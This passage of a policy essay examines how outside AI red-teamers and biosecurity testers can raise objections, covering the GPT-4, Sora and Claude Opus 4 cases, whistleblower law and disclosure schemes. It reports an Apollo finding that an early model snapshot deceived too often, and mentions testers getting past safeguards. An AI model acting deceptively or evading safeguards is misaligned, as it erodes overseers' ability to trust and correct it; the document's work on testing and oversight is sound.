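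Of the four cases, this one went best for the tester. Readers saw the objection in full, and Anthropic did not release the snapshot Apollo had warned about. It is unclear how much Apollo's warning contributed to that, because Anthropic had noticed the same problem itself. Anthropic's reply doesn't address the advice against internal use. But publishing the dissent evidently did not stop Apollo from getting more work, since Google DeepMind named it as a tester of Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026.

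This route depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide what goes into their own accounts of outside testing, and either could cut a warning like Apollo's to a sentence or leave it out.

### Turning down further work

A tester can also finish the job and refuse the next one. They then lose income and the chance to see the next model, and the refusal puts little pressure on a company that can hire someone else. The NDA still applies after the work ends, so the tester usually can't explain the refusal in public. If a well-known organisation stopped appearing in a company's system cards, journalists might ask why, but nobody would notice the absence of one academic whom the company had never named.

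Testers probably have more leverage if they refuse before the work begins, when they can insist on better terms. By the time they think a launch is unsafe, the company already has their findings.

### Telling a government

Governments can restrict access to a model, a power that testers lack. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. It gradually restored them after negotiations. Around the same time, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials.

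Neither step is known to have started with a warning from an outside tester. But a tester who convinced the right official could evidently get a result much faster than Labenz got one from the board. The government institutes that already test models for the companies are the natural places to try, because their staff can understand a technical warning and know how to keep it secret.

A tester who volunteers confidential information to an official may be breaking their contract, and it is uncertain whether the law would protect them. They also lose control of what happens next, since the official may do nothing or may impose a much broader restriction than the tester wanted.

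### Going public

The scientists who spoke to The New York Times each found a way to reduce their personal risk. Relman kept to his confidentiality agreement by not naming the product, so his complaint about insufficient fixes put no pressure on its maker. The scientist in the Midwest withheld his own name because he feared reprisals.

On 26 November 2024, artists whom OpenAI had invited to try Sora before its release protested much less cautiously, by putting a working connection to the tool online for anyone to use. In *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion, that OpenAI was using them for publicity, and that they needed its approval to share any video. They did not argue that Sora was dangerous, and they said they were not against AI as a tool for art.

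OpenAI cut off the connection after three hours and paused access for all the testers, around 300 artists by the protesters' count. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reported the company's reply that taking part was voluntary and testers did not have to give feedback. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI said that artists only had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves. Users had made 217 videos before the connection was cut. Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, wrote that the protesters knowingly gave up their access and any part in OpenAI's future projects.

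The leak attracted international press coverage, but it is a poor example for a biosecurity tester to follow. It let people make free videos for three hours, which did little harm, whereas giving the public a helpful-only model for that long could cause the damage the tester was worried about.

| Case | Objection | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 (Labenz) | OpenAI lacked control of the model, and the next one might be too dangerous | Staff, then a board member | OpenAI removed him from the red team and later launched GPT-4, which he had supported |
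| Sora, 2024 (artists) | Unpaid work, use for publicity and control over what they shared | Leaked access and an open letter | OpenAI paused access for all testers, and the protesters gave up future work with it |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 (OpenAI's own testers) | The model "felt" slightly off | Internal review | OpenAI launched the update, withdrew it within days and admitted the mistake |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 (Apollo) | An early snapshot deceived too often to deploy | Written advice to Anthropic | Anthropic printed the advice, changed the model and released it without results from Apollo's tests on the final version |

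### Why testers depend on the companies

Labenz was unpaid and still worried about his relationship with OpenAI, so money is only part of the problem. Testers also need access to unreleased models, which only the company can give, and a tester who cares about the risks will want to see the next model too.

METR is about as independent as a testing organisation can be. It takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of the leading ones and relies mainly on charitable funding. But it uses "significant" free access to the companies' models. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. It produced 12 in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three without any company's involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download. METR can also test an American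 company's model without its help once the model is public, but by then it is too late to object to the launch.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 acknowledged that METR gave companies the option to leave the project without any announcement, partly because it needed good working relationships with them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left, perhaps after seeing METR's private findings.

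The same need led METR to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and companies removed several details that supported its main claims. A reader commenting under the report's summary observed that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Still, METR kept the final say over the report and showed the companies a draft only a week before publication, which it considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

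A university virologist on a short contract is in a much weaker position than METR. If the virologist falls out with one company, the few others may hear about it and choose someone easier to work with. No blacklist of biosecurity testers has become public, but companies wouldn't need one, because they can decline to hire a tester again.

Companies also have little to gain commercially from a tester who slows them down. Aviv Ovadya, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, argued in Futurism's *How About a Break?* that there were "few incentives" to red-team at all, let alone to delay releases long enough for it. He wanted a more democratic process involving a larger, more representative group of people.

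### The case against giving testers a veto

Companies have good reason not to let a single tester stop a launch, because each tester sees only part of the evidence. Apollo tested a snapshot that Anthropic had not finished fixing, and none of its tests used the kind of ordinary instructions most customers would give. Labenz knew nothing about OpenAI's launch plans. His opinion of the company improved considerably when he learned that it was trying out its safeguards on a weaker model first.

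The number of testers makes the problem worse. More than 400 outsiders worked on GPT-5. Suppose each had a veto and a 1% chance of objecting to a safe launch. If they erred independently, the chance that at least one would block the launch would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. Real testers would share some mistakes, which lowers the figure, but individual vetoes would still stop many launches for bad reasons. Delaying a model that would help with medicine or research also does harm, as Labenz recognised when he supported GPT-4.

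This is a strong argument against giving every tester a veto, but a much weaker one for dismissing a tester's objection, because the company decides how much its testers see. OpenAI could have told Labenz what conditions GPT-4 had to meet, and Anthropic could have sent Apollo the final Claude Opus 4. People who have all the evidence can also misjudge it. OpenAI's leaders had the test results, the user trials and the experts' comments on the GPT-4o update, and gave too little weight to the only warning among them.

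### Did the April publicity change anything?

The most prominent event after the Times article was an open letter to legislators five weeks later, on 4 June 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did Relman, Esvelt and the executive director of SecureBio. The full text is in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

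The signatories wanted Congress to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA, which laboratories order online. Sellers would have to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify that the customer was legitimate, and keep records so that investigators could trace orders. Makers of machines that produce DNA would also have to screen requests. The signatories did not ask for limits on AI models, compulsory testing before release, or new rights for testers. They called the evidence on how much AI now contributes to biological threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

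DNA manufacturers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, and many of the largest sellers already screen orders voluntarily. This weakens the possible objection that the AI companies were asking Congress to regulate somebody else's industry. Screening also makes sense as a defence against the danger Esvelt demonstrated in 2023, when he bought the components that a chatbot had listed. But it does not address Relman's complaint that a company had not put enough safeguards on its model.

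The article did not necessarily cause the letter that followed it. Sellers had founded a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009. A House subcommittee discussed AI and biosecurity on 17 December 2025 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025). Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory in February 2026, two months before the article. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to factors including bipartisan security concerns, industry support for binding rules, and biosecurity incidents.

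The article may have brought the campaign some extra attention or a few signatures. Fortune's story on the letter, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), mentioned the Times's reporting, but the letter itself does not refer to it. An FAI fellow told Fortune that the aim was to show lawmakers that the AI and DNA industries were equally concerned. He said he hoped Congress would now pass the Cotton–Klobuchar bill.

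The government has since taken partial action. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a federal screening policy for publicly funded science, which Congress would have to extend to everyone else. For AI, as late as September 2026, the physician Céline Gounder wrote that there were "no legal guardrails" against the sort of misuse that Anthropic had just disclosed (Gounder 2026, in *Anthropic report*). She was discussing the five accounts of worrying research that the company had blocked voluntarily.

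The companies' products changed after April, though not all in the same direction. When SecureBio repeated its refusal test in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro had become stricter and GPT-5.5 more permissive, although the Times had criticised both companies' chatbots. Google may have added its new filter because of the bad publicity, SecureBio's results or something unrelated. Outsiders still can't tell whether the product Relman tested has improved.

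## Does the law protect a contractor who discloses a danger?

Suppose an independent scientist in California has signed an NDA and been paid by an AI company to test a chatbot. A week before launch, the scientist believes the model would give dangerous help with biology. The scientist can safely tell the company. Reporting confidentially to a government official is riskier, but it has fairly good legal support if the company seems to be breaking a law. There is very little legal support for going to a newspaper.

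The company might retaliate against a contractor by ending the contract or never offering another. It might also sue for breach of the NDA or for revealing a trade secret. Most whistleblower laws mainly address retaliation, so they don't necessarily stop a lawsuit over the NDA.

| Whom the scientist tells | Could the company sue? | Could the company drop the scientist? |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Very unlikely, since it is entitled to the findings | Probably, unless a court treats the scientist as an employee |
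| A state or federal official, in confidence | Not for revealing a trade secret, if the only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law; a contract claim is possible, but a court might reject it | Probably, with the same exception |
| A newspaper | Yes, on both grounds | Yes; California's AI law doesn't protect even employees who do this |

None of this is legal advice. A real case would depend on the whole contract, including which state's or country's law governs it.

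### Whom California's AI law covers

SB 53, California's law on the largest AI models, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from warning certain people, or retaliate against an employee who warns them. The list includes the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not the press.

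A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That describes a biosecurity tester's work quite well, but the definition doesn't mention contractors.

To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". For biology, this means a foreseeable risk that a model's expert-level help with a weapon will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Google defended the Gemini chats by saying the information was already public, and that defence could therefore become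 a legal argument against a whistleblower.

A scientist whose contract calls them independent may still be an employee in law, but they might have to prove it. *Bennett v. Rancho Cal. Water Dist.* (2019) concerned Shawn Bennett, who provided computer support to a California water district. He complained that the district had wrongly classed him as a contractor, and it ended his contract. A jury awarded him $794,000 under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. The California Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the judge had not made Bennett prove that he was an employee. State bodies had already disagreed about his status. One counted him as an employee for his pension, while another denied him unemployment benefit because it found that he wasn't one.

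The law has since become more favourable to workers. Since 2020, the Labor Code has presumed that a paid worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows that the worker is free from its control, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade of the same kind. SB 53's whistleblower rules are part of the same code. An AI company would find it awkward to argue that testing its own model is outside its usual business. But the presumption has many exceptions, including one for contracts between businesses, which might cover a scientist who works through their own consultancy. No court is known to have decided whether a hired tester can use the presumption to become a covered employee.

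SB 53 also doesn't specify whose employee the person must be. An employee of a testing organisation who assesses these risks could therefore argue that they qualify. The company could answer that the legislature meant only its own staff, and no court is known to have settled that question either.

The older laws do little to help a scientist who is a true contractor. Section 1102.5 protects employees, and the Court of Appeal held in *Sistare-Meyer v. YMCA* (1997) that contractors can't bring the usual claim for a dismissal that violates public policy. A professor at the University of California is covered by section 1102.5, as Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice* shows, but as an employee of the university, not of an AI company the professor advises on the side. The section also has a gap for trade secrets. *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, a California regulator's guide archived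 in 2019, warned that state law did not protect private-sector employees whose disclosures revealed a trade secret.

SB 53 gives contractors one place to report "critical safety incidents", the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must accept reports from any member of the public. But most of the incidents the law defines involve harm that has already happened, so a warning about an upcoming launch would not normally qualify. The law also doesn't protect members of the public from lawsuits over what they report.

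### The immunity for trade secrets

Federal law gives contractors more protection on trade secrets. Under section 1833 of title 18 of the US Code, nobody is liable "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Companies must tell their workers, including contractors and consultants, about this immunity. A company that leaves the notice out of a worker's contract can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker in a trade-secret case under the federal statute. The contract excerpts OpenAI published don't include the notice, though the full contracts may.

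The immunity is useful even before the scientist tells an official. OpenAI's confidentiality clause, read literally, would stop a tester from showing the contract to a lawyer, but Section 1833 at least prevents the company from bringing a trade-secret claim over a confidential conversation with a lawyer about a suspected violation.

It applies only if the scientist suspects a violation of law, and a model can be dangerous even if the company has broken no law. SB 53 narrows this gap somewhat. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company has promised certain safeguards before release and the scientist has seen that they are missing, the scientist may well have a violation to report. But these duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations,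 and a smaller model may still be dangerous.

The immunity is also limited to trade-secret law and doesn't mention contracts. A company that can't sue a scientist for revealing a trade secret may still try to sue over the same conversation as a breach of the NDA. The scientist would argue that Congress can't have meant to protect a report under trade-secret law and let the company punish it under contract law. That is reasonable, but it isn't in the statute's wording, and neither the US Supreme Court nor the California Supreme Court is known to have ruled on it.

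The immunity covers disclosures to officials and attorneys, so it doesn't apply to a newspaper interview. A contractor who gives one is fairly unlikely to go to prison, because the main offence in title 18 of the US Code requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. The owner can sue for damages without proving that intent.

### When judges refuse to enforce an NDA

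If no statute overrides the NDA, the scientist would have to rely on a general rule of contract law. Judges can refuse to enforce a promise if public policy clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it, according to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow. Judges look for that policy in statutes and earlier decisions, and consider how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the promise.

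Judges are most willing to do this when a company tries to keep people from talking to the authorities. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a drug company whose settlement agreements stopped employees from helping the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, investigate sexual harassment. The court thought the agency could not do its job if companies could buy witnesses' silence.

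*Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a case about an oil well, is closer to the scientist's position because it involved a contractor. The well's operators had hired a firm to survey the well and keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted under a neighbour's land, and the firm told the neighbour. The operators sued for breach of contract and lost, because the court would not enforce a promise to conceal what looked like the taking of someone else's oil. The firm had told a private party, so the rule isn't limited to disclosures to the government. But the neighbour was the victim of a specific wrong, whereas a newspaper's readers would be possible victims of an attack that might never happen.

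The federal appeals court that covers California has been more cautious. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a former employee had copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files to support a claim that her employer had defrauded the government. The court saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers but did not adopt one. It held that such an exception would not have protected her because she had taken far too much, and the company won on its contract claim.

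These cases suggest that the scientist should send the attorney general a short, confidential account that names the law the company may be breaking. The scientist would then have a good chance of defeating a contract claim. Sending a full set of transcripts would lower that chance and also spread dangerous information.

Either side could cite SB 53. The scientist could point out that the legislature called whistleblower protections "key instruments" of transparency and banned contracts that silence employees about this danger. The company could reply that the legislature considered who should have this protection and chose employees. The scientist seems to have the stronger argument when the report goes only to an official named in SB 53, since a contractor's warning is as useful to the attorney general as an employee's. No court is known to have decided whether an NDA can stop an AI tester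 from making such a report.

A disclosure to the press is much harder to defend. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the same appeals court held that the federal law protecting people who report corporate fraud did not cover leaks to the media, so it did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper. The case was about retaliation, not an NDA, but it shows how closely judges follow a whistleblower statute's list of who may receive a report. Relman's refusal to name the company when he spoke to The New York Times was a sensible way to reduce this risk.

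### Two bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill the largest gap in the scientist's protection from retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It covers employees and independent contractors, both current and former. The company could not fire, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against them for reporting an "AI violation". Such violations include any breach of federal law connected with AI and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

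The scientist would therefore not need to identify a law that had been broken. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider this the bill's most important feature, because many of the most serious risks from AI are not yet illegal. They also prefer the bill's standard to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

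The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. Like SB 53, it does not protect reports to the press. A successful whistleblower would get their position back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. They would complain first to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days.

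The bill might not protect unpaid testers, because it defines an employer as someone who "pays any compensation" to the person doing the work. Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 without pay, and some of OpenAI's outside assessors turn down payment, perhaps to look more independent. Free access to a model might count as compensation, but the bill doesn't address this.

The bill's effect on NDAs is also unclear. No contract could waive the rights it creates, so a scientist who signed an NDA would still have them. But the bill protects only a "lawful act", and a company might argue that breaking an NDA isn't one. The bill also doesn't expressly forbid a lawsuit for breach of contract, though a court might treat one as harassment.

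Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, presents the bill as an answer to NDAs that discourage people from talking to the government. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants clearer wording and recommends copying a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to impede reports. That rule already protects a tester who tells the SEC that a company has misled investors, but few warnings about a chatbot's biology capabilities would qualify. AIWI also recommends protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

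The bill has made little progress. As of June 2026, the last action listed in Legisletter's *S. 1792* was the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley's original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues describe this coverage as something the amendment adds. In early December, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still considering what to include in the defence bill, so the amendment's fate was uncertain.

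The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would put a duty on the company instead. Designated developers would have to report certain events and capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, with fines of up to $2 million per violation for each day they failed to do so. These include capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" the development of biological weapons by helping people who would otherwise lack the means. This duty could apply before anyone was harmed, unlike the duty to report most incidents under SB 53.

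An outside tester's warning could start the seven-day reporting period, which begins when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that there is something to report. If the scientist had told the company in writing that the model had reached that level, the company would find it hard to claim ignorance. It could still say that its own experts disagreed, as OpenAI's staff did about most of the ChatGPT Agent submissions that red-teamers had considered unsafe. The bill gives individuals no reporting channel and no protection from retaliation, so the scientist would have to trust the company to pass on the warning.

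Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 25 June 2026. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce with no cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and in August PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed it as introduced. Neither Moran's bill nor Grassley's had become law by early December.

The executive branch has moved faster, but it too relies on the companies. In October, a White House task force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The process he describes is for labs to report to federal officials, not for a contractor who disagrees with the lab.

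### How the rules differ in the European Union

A freelance tester working for a company in the European Union would be in a much stronger position. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers self-employed people, those who work for contractors, and volunteers, so an unpaid tester could qualify. Its examples of retaliation include the two that a freelancer has most reason to fear, blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for services.

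People who follow the directive's rules also do not breach an NDA, or any other restriction on disclosure, if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. They can use the same defence against a trade-secret claim, and no agreement can take these rights away.

The directive protects testers only if they report a breach of EU law in one of the areas it covers. As in most American law, reporting a danger alone is not enough. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to public health and safety, and launching a model without adequate biological safeguards might breach that duty. Since 2 August 2026, the directive's protections have applied to people who report infringements of the Act. The tester need not wait for the launch, because the directive also covers breaches that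 are "very likely to occur".

The tester can report internally or go straight to the authorities. For AI there is a dedicated route, an online tool that the European Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025, which accepts anonymous reports about possible breaches of the AI Act. Under the directive, a tester who goes public is protected only if at least one of these conditions applies:

- They had already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, and an authority can extend it to six in justified cases.
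- They had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- They had reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or had little chance of working, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

With a launch a week away, three months is too long to wait, so the tester would probably rely on imminent danger. A pandemic would be irreversible, but the company would argue that a model nobody can use yet is not an imminent danger, and that an attack would still need a capable attacker and a laboratory. No court is known to have applied these conditions to an AI model. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so the details vary by country.

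The Californian scientist can't count on any of this. The directive has no nationality test, and the AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, so the scientist could send a report to the AI Office. But an American court hearing a claim under a Californian contract would not have to apply European whistleblower law. The scientist might be worse off than if they had reported at home, because the American trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to "a Federal, State, or local government official", which probably doesn't include an official in Brussels.

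## How could findings reach the public safely and without a company veto?

A tester who has to rely on whistleblower law is already in a dispute with the company. It would be better to decide before testing begins who will learn of a finding, when, and in how much detail. This is hard because publishing a finding can push a company to fix its product, but it can also give someone dangerous biological knowledge they lacked.

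Too much secrecy also does harm. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and others (2024) describe what they and their colleagues experienced while testing AI models. Researchers were unsure whether to publish their results, methods or prompts. Some told only close contacts what they had found, which delayed disclosure, especially of the most sensitive findings.

### Why a software deadline doesn't suit biology

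Computer security researchers use a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, then publishes when the deadline passes or the maker releases a fix. The maker therefore can't keep the flaw secret by doing nothing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) suggests formalising the practice for AI testing. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank.

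Once people have installed a software patch, the published details of the flaw are of little use against them. A new filter on a chatbot stops that chatbot from giving a dangerous answer, but the answer is still correct. If a tester published accurate instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, people could copy and use them without a chatbot, even years after the company had fixed its model.

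The tester's judgement should therefore become public at the deadline, but the biological content never should. Details of how the tester got past the safeguards might become safe to publish after a fix, but only if the same method doesn't work on other models. An attack that works on one model can also work on another, as the UK AI Security Institute found at OpenAI, and nobody can fix every downloaded copy of a model.

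A 90-day deadline is also too long when a model is about to launch. One of the GPT-5 snapshots that SecureBio tested was dated 13 July 2025. If a tester had reported a serious problem that day, the deadline would have expired on 11 October, more than two months after the model's release on 7 August. A better deadline would be the launch or a fixed number of days, whichever came first. A company that needed more time could postpone the launch.

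A warning without technical content is probably safest to publish before launch, because attackers can't yet try the product. They might remember the warning on launch day, but by then the company would have had a chance to act on it.

### One finding, three audiences

Suppose a virologist tests a model snapshot with its safeguards on. In three of ten attempts, the model solves a practical problem that would have held up a trained biologist doing work that could contribute to a weapon. The virologist thinks the launch should wait, but the company's staff think the answer adds little to what is in published papers.

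The finding could go to three audiences in decreasing detail:

| Audience | What they receive | What the tester leaves out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company and a cleared official | The full conversations, the snapshot's label, the number of attempts and the reasons for concern | Nothing | Within a day or two |
| Other developers | A severity grade, the general kind of help, and whether the safeguards were on | The pathogen, the questions, the answers and any method of getting past the safeguards | Once the official has checked the grade |
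| The public | The company, the model, the grade, the important dates, the company's reply, and whether the tester has confirmed a fix | All technical content | At launch, or after a fixed period if that comes first |

The official is needed because the company can't judge its own product neutrally. Someone with security clearance at CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could repeat the test and decide whether the virologist or the staff had the stronger case. Otherwise the public would have to take the expert's word, as readers of The New York Times had to take Relman's. The drawback is that there would be another copy of a dangerous transcript to protect. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk for test results.

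Other developers need to know because their models may have the same problem, and an attacker who fails with one chatbot can try another. They can work out roughly where to look from a grade and a general description. If a developer couldn't find the problem, the official could decide whether to share more. The company might fear that a rival would mention its bad grade in advertisements, so the developers would have to agree to keep the grades confidential until the public statement.

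That statement could be very short. It might report that a named model, with its safeguards on, gave an outside tester help that the tester graded as serious. It could add that the company learned of this on 4 May and disputes the grade, and that the tester had not confirmed a fix by the launch on 20 May. An attacker would learn almost nothing about biology from this, but a customer or legislator could ask the company what it did in those 16 days. Unlike the published account of Relman's test, the statement would name the company.

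Testers and companies would have to agree before the test on what each grade means, and the official would have to apply the same scale to every company. Testers and companies can disagree widely about severity, as red-teamers and OpenAI's staff did over ChatGPT Agent. If each tester used a personal scale, the public couldn't interpret a grade of "serious", and companies could fairly complain about false alarms.

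### Agreeing publication rights before the test

A company could block this arrangement if its contract required written approval for every disclosure, as OpenAI's published terms do, so the tester would need a contractual right to issue the public statement. The company could still review the draft, but could remove only trade secrets and information hazards. The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report came fairly close to this.

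A few other terms would matter almost as much. The company should have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps ten days, after which the tester could publish. It should give a reason for each deletion, and the tester should be free to tell readers that the company had deleted something.

Companies could easily abuse the exception for information hazards. Almost everything a biosecurity tester writes concerns dangerous biology, so a company that disliked a conclusion could call it a hazard. The cleared official would be better placed than the company to settle such disputes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests a sensible limit for the internal reports that companies show to testers: redact sensitive information that isn't core to the results. If the same limit applied to publication, testers would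 have to remove the pathogen's name but could still publish the severity grade.

Companies might respond by showing testers less, or by hiring people who don't ask for these rights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already recommends giving outside testers only the minimum information necessary. It also says that protocols for sharing findings still need work. If only one company accepted these terms, it would also risk bad headlines that its rivals avoided. The terms are therefore more likely to spread if companies adopt them together or a law requires them.

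### Safe harbour for work on public models

Researchers who test public chatbots on their own, as Esvelt apparently did, may not have signed an NDA, but the company's terms of service still apply to them. Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and other researchers feared lawsuits.

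The paper proposed two protections, called safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend the researcher's account. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of the seven major developers studied offered comprehensive protection. Security research on ordinary software already had voluntary promises from companies and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

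Longpre and colleagues wrote only about released models, while Hurel and colleagues also cover pre-release testing. Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts with outside testers include a liability waiver or safe harbour for good-faith research. The same contracts would require testers to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. This is a reasonable exchange, but only the developer is sure to get the warning. A promise not to sue over the research also might not protect a tester who publishes the result.

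A technical safe harbour is riskier in biology than in most fields because account bans are a safeguard, and an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts. Biology seems to need some vetting of this kind, although it would favour people at well-known institutions.

Safe harbour would help people in Esvelt's position much more than people in Relman's, because a promise about public accounts doesn't release a tester from an NDA.

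### Deeper and safer access

Better access would give testers stronger evidence for an objection. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels:

- **AL1:** Testers can question the model, including helpful-only versions, read its chain of thought and switch its filters off. They also get basic information about its training and safeguards.
- **AL2:** Testers can also retrain the model on their own data and see how likely it is to choose each possible next word. The company explains its own tests in detail.
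- **AL3:** Testers can also examine and change the model's internal workings, and they receive the company's full test reports and transcripts.

With AL1, a biosecurity tester can already find out the two things that matter most, what the model knows and how much the safeguards let through. AL2 would help with rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The word probabilities available at AL2 could give a better estimate of the failure rate from the same number of attempts.

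Time matters as much as depth. All three levels assume that testers get at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. But a longer test takes more staff time and can delay a launch. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the findings no longer apply to the version the company releases.

Deeper access also creates more opportunities for theft. A tester might work out parts of the model's design, and a leaked record of the safeguards' weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage these risks and that AL2 is "clearly within reach". That is plausible for an organisation like METR, but a virologist working alone may lack the skills to use AL2 or the means to secure it. Charnock and colleagues also suggest an NDA as one protection, which might reduce what testers can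 disclose, despite their deeper access, unless they have separate publication rights.

RUSI's work aims to make companies comfortable with this kind of access. Its taskforce consulted 39 experts, with support from Google. Hurel and colleagues match each type of access with its risks and recommend controls such as screening staff, requiring hardware security keys and making accounts expire automatically. They also recommend logging and reviewing testers' sessions, which could expose a leak but might also show the company that a tester was forming an objection before the tester was ready to raise it.

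These controls would be expensive for an individual academic. A government institute could help by providing a secure room for visiting experts. The RUSI paper considers only independent researchers and testing companies, so it doesn't settle how a government official should receive a disputed finding.

### Who pays and who chooses

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that outside testing can't reach the necessary depth and scale without a clear way to pay for it. The company usually pays, so a tester may worry about losing the next contract.

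Banning financial ties would only partly help. The *FRONTIER Act*, one of three major AI safety proposals in Congress, would require large developers to hire outside auditors to check that they follow their own safety rules. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer pay its auditor but bar either from having a financial interest in the other. An auditor that owned no shares in a client could still want to keep its business.

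Developers could remove this incentive by all paying into a common fund and letting an independent body choose the testers. A tester who delayed one company's launch could then still get work on the next model. But companies would have to share secrets with testers they hadn't chosen, and the body would need enough expertise to judge whether a confident virologist was also a good one. It could also start to favour certain testers.

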